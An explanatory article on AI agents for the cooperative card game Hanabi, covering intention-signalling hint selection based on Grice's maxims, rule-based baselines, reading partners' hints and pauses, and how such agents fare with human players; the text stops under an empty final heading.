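# Agents that show their intentions in cooperative games, and how they fare with human players

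## Hanabi, and what it means to read a partner's intentions

An intentional agent is a computer player that decides what its partner should do and chooses actions that convey this. In a cooperative game the players share one score, so each does better when the other can work out what a move was for. Working this out is the main difficulty in Hanabi, a card game by Antoine Bauza that won the German Spiel des Jahres (Game of the Year) award in 2013. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand but their own, and the rules limit what they may tell each other. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, built an intentional agent for the two-player game and tested two versions of it, along with an older design, on 224 people. Their experiment bears on whether people do better with agents they can understand or merely like them more.

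### Rules and scoring

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only their partner's cards.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A played card goes onto its colour's stack if it comes next in order. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and counts as a misplay, and the third misplay ends the game. The pair starts with eight hint tokens. Giving a hint uses one, and discarding a card or completing a stack restores one. To give a hint, a player names one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand, as Bauza's rule sheet, *Hanabi*, requires. These are called the touched cards. After playing or discarding, a player draws a replacement, and once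 someone has drawn the last card, each player gets one more turn.

A pair has too few hint tokens to identify every card fully, even though a single hint can touch several cards. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a pair aiming for a perfect game can give at most 29 hints: the initial eight, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The pair must play 25 cards, and fully identifying a card by hints takes one for its colour and one for its rank. Discarding earns more hints but can lose points. If the pair discards both green 2s, it can't play any green card above the 1 and loses four points.

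A perfect game scores 25, one point for every card on the stacks. Researchers disagree about how to score a game that ends on the third misplay. Under strict scoring, which follows the published rules, the game scores zero, while under partial scoring the pair keeps a point for each card it played correctly. Eger and colleagues knew the official rule but used partial scoring so that they could compare their results with earlier work; Bard and colleagues used strict scoring. The choice makes a large difference to scores when people play with machines. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, examined 2,040 recorded games between people and the three agents of the 2017 experiment and found that 57.4% had ended on a third misplay. The mean score was 12.1 points by partial scoring and 7.2 by strict scoring. Eger and colleagues expect people to reach 15 to 20 points in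 a first game with an unfamiliar human partner, though they base this on experience, not data.

### Why a hint conveys more than it states

Suppose the game has just begun and your partner holds no red cards. Your partner points at one card in your hand and tells you that it is red. The literal content of a hint is what it states under the rules, without any inference about why the partner gave it. Here, the card could be any of the deck's ten red cards, and only the three 1s can be played on an empty table. A player who relied only on the literal content would expect the play to fail seven times in ten and would not play the card.

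Most players would play the card. Their partner can see it and chose to use a scarce token on it rather than hint at something else, most likely because it is a 1. Bard and colleagues point out that the choice of colour over rank can also carry information. If the partner names the colour of a playable 1 when the rank was also available, perhaps another card in the player's hand is a 1 that is not playable. The paper reports that even beginners signal and play this way in their first game, although it gives no measurements.

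Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, examined cards that experienced players played immediately after a colour hint touched them. These plays failed about 41 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal content. The players came from an online community that teaches its members how to read hints, so casual players may well do worse.

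The habit of asking what a partner wanted extends far beyond card games, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made it central to his account of how people predict behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those goals given those beliefs. People take this stance when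 they expect a chess computer to leave a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook.

Dennett also holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a true believer, though he acknowledged that this thesis had persuaded few people. Designers of a Hanabi agent can do without the thesis, because they need only the observation that people adopt the intentional stance towards machines. Eger and colleagues take this observation from Dennett's earlier paper, *Intentional Systems* (1971). They add that people are forgiving about what counts as rational, so a few odd moves will not stop a player from looking for a purpose. Designers can therefore use an agent's moves to communicate, but people will also see a purpose in hints that had none.

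### Grice's maxims

Which purpose will they find? Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, offered a theory of this for ordinary talk. Conversation is usually a cooperative enterprise, and hearers assume that each contribution suits its purpose. Grice sorted the more specific expectations under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to make your contribution true.
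- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, and avoid ambiguity.

Hearers use these expectations to infer things the speaker never stated, which Grice called conversational implicatures. His theory of meaning covers actions as well as sentences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a driver stops at an intersection at night and an oncoming car flashes its lights. The driver concludes that the other person wants to point out that the driver's own lights are off, and believes they are off partly for that reason. Grice also allowed for cases in which the speaker intends the hearer to do something. A hint in Hanabi, such as that a card is red, is a statement that often also serves as a request to play the card.

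Eger and colleagues built their agent on the maxims of relation and manner, and the rules of Hanabi help to explain why. The maxim of quality adds almost nothing, since a legal hint is always true. Quantity adds little, because the rules limit each hint to one colour or one rank. Players still have to choose which true hint to give. The maxim of relation leads the partner to expect a hint about a card they can act on now, and the maxim of manner leads them to expect that the hint is about the touched cards themselves and not an indirect message about others.

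An agent that ignores these expectations can mislead its partner with an accurate hint. Eger and colleagues imagine a player who holds four red cards, none of them playable. Telling this player which cards are red rules out many possibilities, which would help a program that plays only when it is certain. A person is likely to conclude that one of the four should be played, and may choose which one by the order in which the cards were drawn. In conversation, a speaker can cancel an unwanted implicature by adding a few words. Hanabi doesn't allow this, so the misreading persists until the player misplays a card.

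Some critics find Grice's maxims too vague to explain much, and people seldom go through the chain of reasoning his theory describes. Neither of these well-known weaknesses rules out using the theory for a card game. A designer can define "relevant" narrowly, for example as "about a card the partner can now play or discard", and players only need to reach the expected conclusion, whether by reasoning or by habit.

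### Three senses of interpretability

Researchers often call an agent interpretable when hints like these make it easier to understand, but they also use that word, and several near-synonyms, for quite different things. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual characters and found "large diversity and inconsistency in the language", with transparency, explainability, expressivity and predictability all used for overlapping ideas.

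An agent can show its intentions to a human partner in three ways. Its actions can reveal its goal, as a well-chosen hint does. Its decision rules can be open to inspection, so that a person who reads them knows what the agent will do. Or it can explain in words its reasons for a move, its view of the situation or its plans. An agent can do any one of these without the others. People in the 2017 experiment had to rely on the agent's actions, because Eger and colleagues did not tell them which agent they were playing with or how it would behave.

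In research on readable actions, legibility is how quickly and surely an observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions. Predictability is how well the actions match what an observer who already knows the goal expects. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of these terms, similarly ties legibility to the goal and predictability to the plan. Definitions vary, however, and *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines predictability as a person's ability to foresee how a behaviour already under way will continue. A Hanabi player who always discards the oldest card that no hint has touched is highly predictable, but the partner learns almost nothing from these discards about what to do.

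The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds explicability, meaning that an agent's behaviour fits what a person expects of it in the task at hand. The book traces all these notions to the same mismatch between the person's picture of the agent and the agent's actual workings or plans. Actions become hard to interpret when they depart from that picture.

### A code that anyone can inspect and few can read

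Some of the best Hanabi programs don't try to read their partners' intentions. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox et al., 2015) adapts its method from a puzzle in which five people each wear a red or a blue hat, see every hat but their own, and guess their own colours aloud in turn. They can agree that the first guesser will say "blue" on seeing an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. That guess is right only half the time, but it lets each of the other four deduce their own colour.

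For five-player Hanabi, where each hand has four cards, Cox and colleagues replaced the hat colours with eight recommendations numbered 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same cards. The player giving the hint finds the right number for each of the other four hands, adds the numbers up and takes the remainder after division by 8. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player clockwise stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3. A colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7, whichever colour it names. In their worked example the hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2, which sum to 6, so the hint-giver gives the third player a colour hint. The player whose number is 4 can see the hands worth 0, 0 and 2, subtracts 2 from 6, and knows to discard the first card.

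With one hint, a player thus instructs four others at once. In a million simulated games, this recommendation strategy averaged 23.00 points. A more elaborate version, the information strategy, uses the same arithmetic to narrow down what the players' cards are. It averaged 24.68 and reached a perfect score in about three games out of four. Eger and colleagues describe the recommendation strategy but quote an average of over 24, which belongs to the information strategy. Cox and colleagues believe that people could use the recommendation strategy after a little practice. Bard and colleagues agree that people could learn it, though they do not consider it intuitive. The information strategy would be harder for people because every player has to keep track of what all the others can deduce about their cards.

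The rules of these codes are public and exact, but a player who has not studied them cannot read the hints and would probably be misled, since a colour hint looks like an invitation to play. The codes also help less when fewer players hear each hint. Bard and colleagues report that a variant of the information strategy averages 24.89 points with five players but 19.45 with two, while a rule-based program without the hat code reaches 22.99 in the two-player game.

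### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

The hat code is an extreme case of a convention, a shared rule for reading more into an action than its literal content. Conventions differ in how much prior agreement they need. The blog post *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* contrasts the code with the rule that a hint about a specific card probably means the partner should play it now, a rule that people find without being told. The finesse, which experienced players teach one another, falls between the two. In its two-player form, a hint about one card signals that the partner should play a different card, from a position both have agreed on. To someone who has not learned the finesse, the hint breaks the maxim of manner.

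Programs that learn by playing also develop conventions, and these need not resemble anything a person would think of. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard, and another that used different colours to show which card to play. Such conventions work as long as both players share them, which self-play guarantees by pairing an agent with a copy of itself. When Bard and colleagues tested eleven learned agents in two-player games, every one averaged 20 points or more in self-play. Scores fell sharply in cross-play, which pairs agents that did not train together, and some agents averaged close to zero with every other agent.

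Every person is a cross-play partner for an agent that has practised only with copies of itself, so its self-play score is weak evidence of how well it will play with people. A designer who wants it to play with strangers has to guess which conventions they will use.

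## Choosing hints that tell the partner what to do

Eger and colleagues implemented the maxims of relation and manner by having their agent predict its partner's likely response to each possible hint. The agent then gives the hint whose predicted response best fits what it has decided the partner should do. The rest of the agent follows the outline of an older program, which was also the baseline in the 2017 experiment.

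### Osawa's Outer State strategy

Osawa (2015), in *Solving hanabi*, introduced the older program, called Outer State. It is a rule-based agent, which Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, define as one that goes down a list of rules in order of priority and carries out the first that applies. Osawa, in *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi*, a Japanese conference paper from the same year, gives five rules for the two-player game:

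1. Play a card that is certain to be playable.
2. Discard a card that is certain never to become playable.
3. If the partner holds a playable card, give a hint about its colour or its rank.
4. If the partner holds none, choose at random a card the partner has no information about, and give a hint about its colour or its rank.
5. If there are no hint tokens for this, discard a card at random.

A player can be certain what to do with a card without fully identifying it. *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, a later paper that builds on Osawa's program, gives the example of a 1 that may be blue, red or yellow. If those three stacks are empty, the card is safe to play whatever its colour. Similarly, once the yellow stack is complete, a player can discard any yellow card without knowing its rank.

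Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, reimplemented Outer State and a simpler strategy of Osawa's called Internal. Unlike Outer State, Internal doesn't track the hints its partner has received, only its own, so it can waste tokens by repeating hints it has already given.

The baseline's hints are the part of its play most likely to confuse a person. When the partner holds a playable card, the program may name either the card's colour or its rank, even if the hint also applies to unplayable cards. When the partner has nothing to play, the program gives a random hint. These hints suit a partner that plays only when it is certain, but they can lead a person to play the wrong card.

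In Osawa's 100 simulated games, the strategy averaged 14.53 points when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 2.20 for players who chose their actions at random and 24.6 for players who could see their own cards. Eger and colleagues wrote their own version, called Outer, as a baseline for their 2017 experiment, and it averaged only 12.8 over 10,000 games with a copy of itself. With a standard deviation of 2.24 points, an average over 100 games has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference is too large to be chance. Osawa also left out the token for completing a stack, which should have made those games slightly harder. The two programs must therefore differ in some detail that Eger and colleagues do not identify. Canaan and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy when they rebuilt the strategy and tested it with a mix of partners. Their version scored 9.70, while Walton-Rivers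 and colleagues had reported 10.2.

### Tracking what each player can know

Eger and colleagues reduce the baseline to four steps: play a card that is certain to be playable, discard one that is certain to be useless, give a hint if possible, and otherwise discard. Their Intentional agent keeps the first two steps but chooses hints and discards differently. Full, the other new agent, also changes the first two steps so that it can act on what the human's hints imply.

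All of this depends on a record of what each card in both hands could be. For each card, the agent keeps a table with five columns for the colours and five rows for the ranks. Each cell contains the number of copies of that colour and rank not yet accounted for. At the start, every column contains 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, as in the full deck.

A hint changes the tables of all five cards in the hand. If a player learns which cards are red, the agent zeroes every cell outside the red column for the red cards, and every cell in the red column for the others. Cards the player can see also lower the counts. Suppose the agent knows that one of its own cards is a 1, and two red 1s are on the table or in the discard pile. If the human then draws the third, the agent can rule out red for its own card. Dividing a cell by the total of its table gives the probability that the card has that identity.

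The agent's tables for the human's cards can only be approximate. The human sees the agent's hand and can subtract those cards as well, but the agent can't see its own hand, so it may count an identity as possible after the human has ruled it out. Eger calls this model of the human's knowledge "simplistic" in his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*.

### Deciding what the partner should do

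Before it considers any hint, the agent gives each card in the human's hand one of four labels, which Eger and colleagues call intentions. It uses the first that fits:

- **Play**, if the card comes next on its stack.
- **Discard**, if the card is useless, meaning that the pair no longer needs it to finish the game.
- **May discard**, if the card is expendable, meaning that another copy remains in the deck or in a player's hand.
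- **Keep**, in all other cases.

The labels depend on what the cards are and how far the stacks have grown, not on what the human knows. They therefore indicate what the human should do, which may differ from what the human is likely to do.

### Predicting the response and scoring the hint

The agent now tries out every possible hint in turn. It first throws out any hint that touches no card, which the rules forbid, and any hint that would tell the human nothing new. It applies each remaining hint to a copy of the human's tables and predicts a response for each touched card:

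- If at least one remaining identity is playable, the human will play the card.
- If none is playable but at least one is expendable, the human will discard it.
- Otherwise the human will keep it.

The agent predicts that the human will keep every card the hint doesn't touch. If the hint touches several cards, the agent doesn't try to guess which one the human will act on first. Eger and colleagues note that expert players often agree on a rule for this, such as playing the leftmost card, but no rule is universal, so the agent treats the choice as arbitrary.

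This model predicts that the human will play a hinted card if even one of its many possible identities is playable, however unlikely that identity is. The reasoning is that a partner who follows Grice's maxims would not have drawn attention to a card without a use for it.

The agent then compares the predicted responses with its labels. A card scores 3 points if the human should play it and is likely to, 2 if the human is likely to discard a useless card, and 1 for an expendable card. If the human might play a card that doesn't fit, or discard one that the pair needs, the agent rejects the hint altogether, however well the other touched cards score. It adds up the points for each surviving hint and gives the one with the highest total above zero. In compact form:

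```
best_hint = none
best_score = 0

for each hint, colours first and then ranks:
    if it touches no card or adds no information: try the next hint
    score = 0
    for each touched card:
        possible = identities that remain after the hint
        if any of them is playable:         response = play
        else if any of them is expendable:  response = discard
        else:                               response = keep

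        if response = play and label = play:                 add 3
        else if response = discard and label = discard:      add 2
        else if response = discard and label = may discard:  add 1
        else if response = play or response = discard:
            reject this hint and try the next one
    if score > best_score:
        best_hint = hint
        best_score = score

return best_hint
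```

If no hint scores above zero, or if there are no tokens, the agent discards a card.

The labels and the requirement of a positive score are based on the maxim of relation. Together they ensure that the agent gives a hint only when the human can do something useful with it. The maxim of manner explains the restriction to touched cards and the rejection of hints that could lead to a wrong move. In Eger's slides, the ban on hints that add no information serves the maxim of quantity.

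The published algorithm lets the agent give a hint that prompts the human to play one card and discard another, provided that both responses fit the labels. This is slightly more permissive than the rule in the slides, where the agent withholds any hint that could serve more than one goal.

### A worked example

Suppose the red stack is at 1 and the other four are empty. Nobody has discarded anything, and the human has received no hints. The human holds red 2, blue 2, green 4, yellow 1 and white 5. The agent labels red 2 and yellow 1 as cards to play. Blue 2 and green 4 each have a second copy, so the human may discard them. There is only one white 5, so the human should keep it.

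The human holds no 3, which leaves nine legal hints:

| Hint | Touched cards | Predicted response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | red 2 | play | 3 points |
| Yellow | yellow 1 | play | 3 points |
| Rank 1 | yellow 1 | play | 3 points |
| Rank 4 | green 4 | discard | 1 point |
| Rank 5 | white 5 | keep | 0 points |
| Rank 2 | red 2, blue 2 | play either card | reject: blue 2 does not fit |
| Blue | blue 2 | play | reject: blue 2 does not fit |
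| Green | green 4 | play | reject: green 4 does not fit |
| White | white 5 | play | reject: white 5 does not fit |

The hints "blue", "green" and "white" all fail because each touches a single card that, as far as the human can tell, might be the 1 that starts its stack. "Rank 4" is safer because no 4 is playable yet, so the agent expects the human to discard the card. If one green 4 were already in the discard pile, the agent would label the other green 4 "keep" and reject this hint too, since the human might think there was a spare copy and discard it.

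The hint "rank 2" shows most clearly how the intentional agent differs from the baseline, Outer State. Outer State could give this hint because it touches a card the human should play. If it chose between the two playable cards with equal chances, and then between colour and rank in the same way, it would say "rank 2" a quarter of the time. The intentional agent never gives this hint in this position, because the human might play the blue 2.

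Three hints tie at 3 points. The agent replaces its current best hint only when a later one scores higher, so the first of the three wins. It tries colours before ranks, so "rank 1" can't win. The paper's pseudocode doesn't fix the order of the colours, but the paper lists red first, and if the agent follows that order, it says "red".

This is arguably the worst of the three choices for a cautious partner. Leaving aside what the human can see in the agent's hand, nine red cards are unaccounted for and two of them are 2s, so "red", taken literally, gives the touched card a 2 in 9 chance of being playable. For "yellow" the chance is 3 in 10. For "rank 1" it is 12 in 14, because only the two spare red 1s would fail. The scoring can't reflect this difference, since it counts one playable identity the same as many. A designer could break ties by choosing the hint that relies least on the human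 guessing the agent's purpose, which here would clearly be "rank 1".

The simulations by Eger and colleagues confirm that these hints need a partner who infers more from them than they literally state. Two Intentional agents averaged 12.6 points, slightly less than the 12.8 of two Outer agents. Both Intentional players gave hints that called for inference, but neither would play a card without being certain it was playable, so games stalled. Paired with Full, which interprets hints by the same logic Intentional uses to give them, Intentional averaged 14.6.

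Now suppose that the agent says "red" and the human gives a hint of their own instead of playing the card. If the agent still has no card it is sure about, it must choose another hint. Repeating "red" would add nothing, so the agent skips it, and "rank 2" is now the best hint. The human already knows which card is red, so "rank 2" would fully identify the red 2. It would also show that the other 2 is not red and can't be playable yet, so the agent predicts that the human will discard it. The hint now scores 3 for the red 2 and 1 for the blue 2, a total of 4. The agent's tables let it build on an earlier hint, even though it doesn't plan to give information in stages.

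The scoring also reproduces a habit of human players. Walton-Rivers and colleagues describe a player who holds a red 1 and a blue 1 when the red stack has already started. The player's partner may hint "blue" to avoid pointing at the useless red 1. The agent would do the same, because "rank 1" would suggest playing both cards. But its model doesn't account for what the player could learn from the choice of colour over rank, since it predicts no reaction to cards that the hint doesn't touch.

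### Choosing a discard

Outer State discards at random when it has nothing better to do. If it knows that one of its cards is a 5 and knows nothing about the other four, it will still throw away the 5 one time in five. Eger and colleagues replaced this with a rule that discards the card with the lowest expected loss of points:

expected loss = sum over all identities of (probability of the identity × points lost by discarding it)

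The probabilities come from the agent's tables for its own hand. The points are much harder to work out, even for a card with a spare copy. If a player discards a green 2 early and the other green 2 is at the bottom of the deck, the pair will probably never finish the green stack. Calculating the points exactly would take too much computation, because the agent would have to consider every possible order of the remaining deck.

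The agent therefore uses a rough estimate. It values cards that will be useful soon above those that will be useful later, so with green at 1, a green 2 is worth more than a green 4. It also values cards with no spare copy above expendable ones. A hint token counts as half a point. This makes the agent more willing to discard a card the pair no longer needs and less willing to discard a 5, because playing the 5 would have completed a stack and restored a token. Eger and colleagues describe these considerations but don't give the exact weights.

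The agent uses its hints as messages, but when it discards, it tries to lose as few points as possible and doesn't consider what the human might conclude. Its discards would also be hard for the human to predict, because few people could calculate expected losses during a game. Walton-Rivers and colleagues instead made an agent, IGGI, that discards its oldest card when it doesn't know of a useless one. They report that this rule makes IGGI much more predictable, though it may occasionally discard a valuable card.

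### Where the design is weak

The agent has one model of a human player and never revises it. It makes the same predictions for beginners and experts, and for a person who has ignored three hints in a row and one who has acted on all three. Some of its predictions are doubtful for almost anyone. A person who learns early in the game that a card is a 4 might well keep it for later, but the agent predicts a discard. Even if the person does discard it, the pair gains little, because the discard only restores the token used for the hint.

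Eger and colleagues suggest using records of games to learn how people respond to hints, then replacing the fixed rules with those learned responses. Kantack (2021) took a related approach in *Reinforcement Learning On Human Decision Models For Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*. He built a model of his own decisions in Hanabi and trained an agent to play with that model. The agent averaged 16.5 points with people it had never played with, and won an internal contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. A model of one person is a narrow basis for predicting others, but it can capture habits that a designer would not think to write down.

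The prediction also leaves out the order in which the human drew the cards, so the agent rejects "rank 2" in the worked example no matter where the red 2 is in the hand. Experienced players rely heavily on position. *Turbo v2*, a guide to a set of conventions for two players, has each player discard their oldest card and offers ways to save a valuable card that would be discarded next. Ignoring position is reasonable for an agent that plays with strangers, who may not share such conventions, but it wastes information when the agent plays with regular partners.

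The agent also ignores the timing of its hints. Canaan and colleagues describe a player who has just drawn a 5 and learns its rank immediately after someone has played a 4. The player will probably conclude that the 5 is the same colour as the 4. The agent's model would also predict a play, but only because some 5 is now playable. It would predict the same response if the hint came several turns later, when a person might look for another explanation. Pauses before a move can also carry information. *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* (2020) presents a later version of the agent that uses the timing of the human's actions.

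The agent is also limited to looking one step ahead. It predicts the immediate response to a hint but not the turns that follow, and it doesn't weigh giving a hint now against saving the token for later. Because hinting comes before discarding in its list of steps, it will use the pair's last token on a 1-point hint and leave the human unable to give a hint on the next turn.

The same short horizon keeps the agent from protecting valuable cards. In the worked example, the hint "rank 5" scores zero, so the agent doesn't warn the human about the white 5. It predicts that the human will keep every untouched card, so it doesn't account for the risk of losing the white 5. But a person with no hints to act on and no tokens to spend has to play or discard a card, possibly the white 5.

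Scoring each card separately creates a further problem, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose the human holds two yellow 1s and the yellow stack is empty. Both cards are playable, so "yellow" scores 6 points and beats any hint about a single playable card. But only one can go on the stack, so a human who then plays the second misplays. Two green 4s in the same hand cause a similar problem. Each counts as expendable because of the other, so "rank 4" scores 2 points, although discarding both would make the last two green points impossible to score. A designer could fix this by treating a second copy in the same hand as a separate case.

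Finally, the agent can play with only one partner. Eger and colleagues point out that with more players, it would also have to decide whom to give a hint to. The prediction would become harder too, because another player might move before the hint's recipient and play the card the hint was about.

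## Reading the partner's hints and pauses

The Intentional agent relies on people to infer more from its hints than they state, but it takes the hints it receives literally. After the hint "green", for example, the human may have to use a second hint token before the agent will play the card. Osawa had already worked on this problem in 2015, with a method that requires a lot of computation. Eger and colleagues found a method that requires much less, and used it in Full, their version of the agent that also interprets the intent behind hints.

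### Listing every possible hand

Osawa added a step to the Outer State strategy, and the resulting agent goes by the name Self Recognition. It takes the extra step when it has no card that is certain to be playable or useless and its partner holds nothing playable either. The step rests on the assumption that the partner follows the same rules as the agent:

1. List every hand the agent could be holding, given what it knows.
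2. Return to the position before the partner's last move, and suppose that the partner was looking at one of these hands.
3. Run the agent's own rules from the partner's side and see which move they produce.
4. If the partner actually did something else, cross that hand off. Repeat for every hand on the list.
5. For each card, count how often each identity appears in the remaining hands. If the most common identity appears more than 2.5 times as often as the next, treat the card as identified.

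The agent then returns to its ordinary rules, so it plays the card if the guessed identity is playable. Osawa chose 2.5 because it gave the highest scores in trial runs, and looked back only one move to save computing time. In 100 games with a copy of itself, the agent averaged 15.85 points, compared with 14.53 for Outer State.

The list can contain up to 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, hands, because each of the five cards has 25 possible identities. After a colour hint that touches one card, up to 5 × 20⁴ = 800,000 remain. Eger and colleagues considered working through such a list too slow for a live game with a person. This was more a judgement about their own setting than a hard limit, since Osawa's group later had people play with a version of the agent.

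### Full's shortcut

Full interprets the hints it receives with the same rule it uses to predict a human's response to a hint, so it treats a hinted card as one to play if any identity the card could still have is playable. When the rule suggests different actions for different cards, Full chooses playing over discarding and discarding over keeping, and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost card.

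This works because the rule needs only a table of what the hint's recipient can know, not the actual cards, and Full has such a table for its own hand. Full checks at most 25 cells for each touched card instead of going through hundreds of thousands of hands.

### One hint, read both ways

Osawa illustrates self-recognition with a hint at the start of a game, when all the stacks are empty. The partner points at the agent's rightmost card and says it is green. Suppose the partner holds no green cards and no 1s. Ten green cards are then unaccounted for, including three 1s and two 2s. Based on the hint's literal content alone, the card is only 1.5 times as likely to be a green 1 as the next candidate, which is below the threshold.

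The agent can also consider why the partner chose this hint. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the agent's other four cards are unplayable and that the partner chooses at random wherever the Outer State rules leave a choice. If the green card is a 1, it is the only playable card in the hand, so the partner will name either its colour or its rank and will say "green" half the time. If it is any other green card, the partner has nothing useful to point out and picks one of the five cards at random, then its colour or its rank, so the chance of "green" is one in ten.

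| Identity | Copies | Chance of the hint "green" | Copies × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| green 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| green 2 | 2 | 1/10 | 0.2 |
| green 3 | 2 | 1/10 | 0.2 |
| green 4 | 2 | 1/10 | 0.2 |
| green 5 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.1 |

Green 1 is now favored over the next candidate by 7.5 to 1, so the agent accepts the guess and plays the card. Considering hands with a second playable card strengthens the case, because a partner who saw a green 4 and a white 1 would have pointed at the white 1 and never said "green".

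Full reaches the same move without any of this. The card could be green 1, green 1 is playable, and so Full plays it.

How safe that is depends on which agent gave the hint. Intentional rejects every hint that might prompt a wrong play, so when it hints "green" here, the card must be the 1. If the partner follows Outer State, the same hint means the card has a 68% chance of being the green 1 (1.5 out of a total of 2.2) in the hands considered above. Self-recognition accounts for the partner's random hints because they are part of the rules it simulates. Full does not account for them and treats every hint as if a partner like itself had given it.

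An agent using self-recognition also learns from moves that are not hints. *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk* gives an example in which the green and yellow stacks are at 1 and the agent knows that its leftmost cards are green. The partner discards. If the leftmost card were a green 2, the partner would have given a hint about it, so the agent can rule out green 2. It can also rule out green 1, since players in this version point out useless cards too, but green 3 remains possible. Full would infer nothing from the discard, because its rule applies only to touched cards after a hint.

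### When giving and reading don't match

Eger and colleagues tested every pairing of Outer, Intentional and Full in 10,000 simulated games, using the same 10,000 shuffles each time. These are the average scores under partial scoring, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Outer | Intentional | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outer** | 12.8 (2.0) | 13.0 (2.1) | 6.9 (4.3) |
| **Intentional** | | 12.6 (2.6) | 14.6 (2.7) |
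| **Full** | | | 17.1 (2.5) |

The pairing of Outer and Full does worst because each misjudges the other's hints. When Full has nothing playable, Outer gives it a random hint, which Full takes as a suggestion to play or discard. Full's hints often leave a card's identity open, and Outer won't act until it is certain. The large standard deviation suggests that some games ended early on a third misplay while others went fairly well.

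Intentional and Full choose their hints and discards in the same way, so replacing Intentional with Full shows the effect of reading by intent. It raises the average score from 14.6 to 17.1 when the partner is Full, and from 12.6 to 14.6 when the partner is Intentional. When the partner is Outer, which doesn't put such intent into its hints, it lowers the average from 13.0 to 6.9.

Intentional scores slightly higher with Outer than with its own copy. The gap is only 0.4 points, but over 10,000 games that is too large to be chance. Intentional plays only when it is certain, and Outer gradually provides that certainty by giving hints even when they have no immediate use. A second Intentional agent does not give such hints, so both agents lack the information they need.

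A person who looks for a purpose in every hint is in much the same position as Full when either plays with Outer. It is harder to tell from the simulations how Full will do with people, because that depends on whether people give hints in a way that fits the assumptions built into Full.

### People don't hint the way the model does

In *Emergence of Cooperative Impression*, Osawa's group had 12 students who had never played Hanabi play with the self-recognition agent, and analysed 23 of the games. The agent made an average of 5.6 guesses per game and got 63% of them right, compared with 84% in 100 simulated games with a copy of itself. Both percentages come from a version with a lower threshold of 1.8, so the threshold can't explain the difference. The agent's scores with people did not differ significantly from those of the same program without self-recognition.

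A likely cause, based on the game records, is that people sometimes gave hints that the agent's own rules would never produce, such as a hint to protect the last remaining copy of a card. The agent took the warning as a signal to play the card, and lost it. Full can make the same error. If a person says "red" to protect a red 5, and Full can't rule out that the card is the next one the red stack needs, it will play the 5. A stricter threshold might prevent some of these misplays in Osawa's agent, but Full has no threshold to adjust.

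Neither method revises its model of the partner after a mistake. This seems a more serious weakness for reading hints than for giving them, because a person who receives a confusing hint can decide not to act on it, whereas a misplay loses the pair a card and one of its three chances. Full can still gain from reading human hints that fit its model imperfectly. Fukushima and colleagues note that if Full used only the record of the game, and its plays failed less often than the literal content of the hints predicts, its human partners must have conveyed something beyond that content.

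### What a pause can add

The timing of a hint is also evidence of what a partner is thinking. Eger and Gruss (2019), in *Wait a Second*, describe a player who draws a card and immediately gets a hint about it. The player will interpret this differently from the same hint given after some hesitation. The quick hint suggests that the partner saw an obvious use for the card, while the slow one may be the best the partner could find.

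Eger and a larger group of colleagues built this into later agents. *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* presents two variants that interpret the human's actions differently, and reports one experiment that tested the intentional component and another that focused on how the agents interpret the information they receive. In his slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, Eger explains that longer thinking times typically indicate less certainty, so the agent uses them to judge how sure the human is about what to do. He reports that an online experiment showed this "can actually help", but doesn't say by how much.

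Results from Japan are less encouraging. In *Development and evaluation of the game agent to add opponent thinking time as indicator of strategy*, Sato, Kato and Osawa (2018) built an agent that used the human's thinking time to estimate how well the person understood its strategy. The agent used this estimate to adjust how much it relied on its guesses about its own hand. The hypothesis about thinking time held up, but neither the scores nor the share of correct guesses improved significantly. People also found this agent less used to the game and less intentional than the conventional one. An agent that acts on one hint but ignores a similar one because the human took longer over it might well look erratic to someone who doesn't know it is timing them.

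Pauses are hard to interpret partly because they can have different causes. A person may be unsure about their own cards, may be looking for a hint that doesn't touch the wrong card, or may have looked away from the screen. An agent that detects uncertainty still has to work out what the person is unsure about, and it can learn little about that from the length of the pause.

### Pauses by the agent

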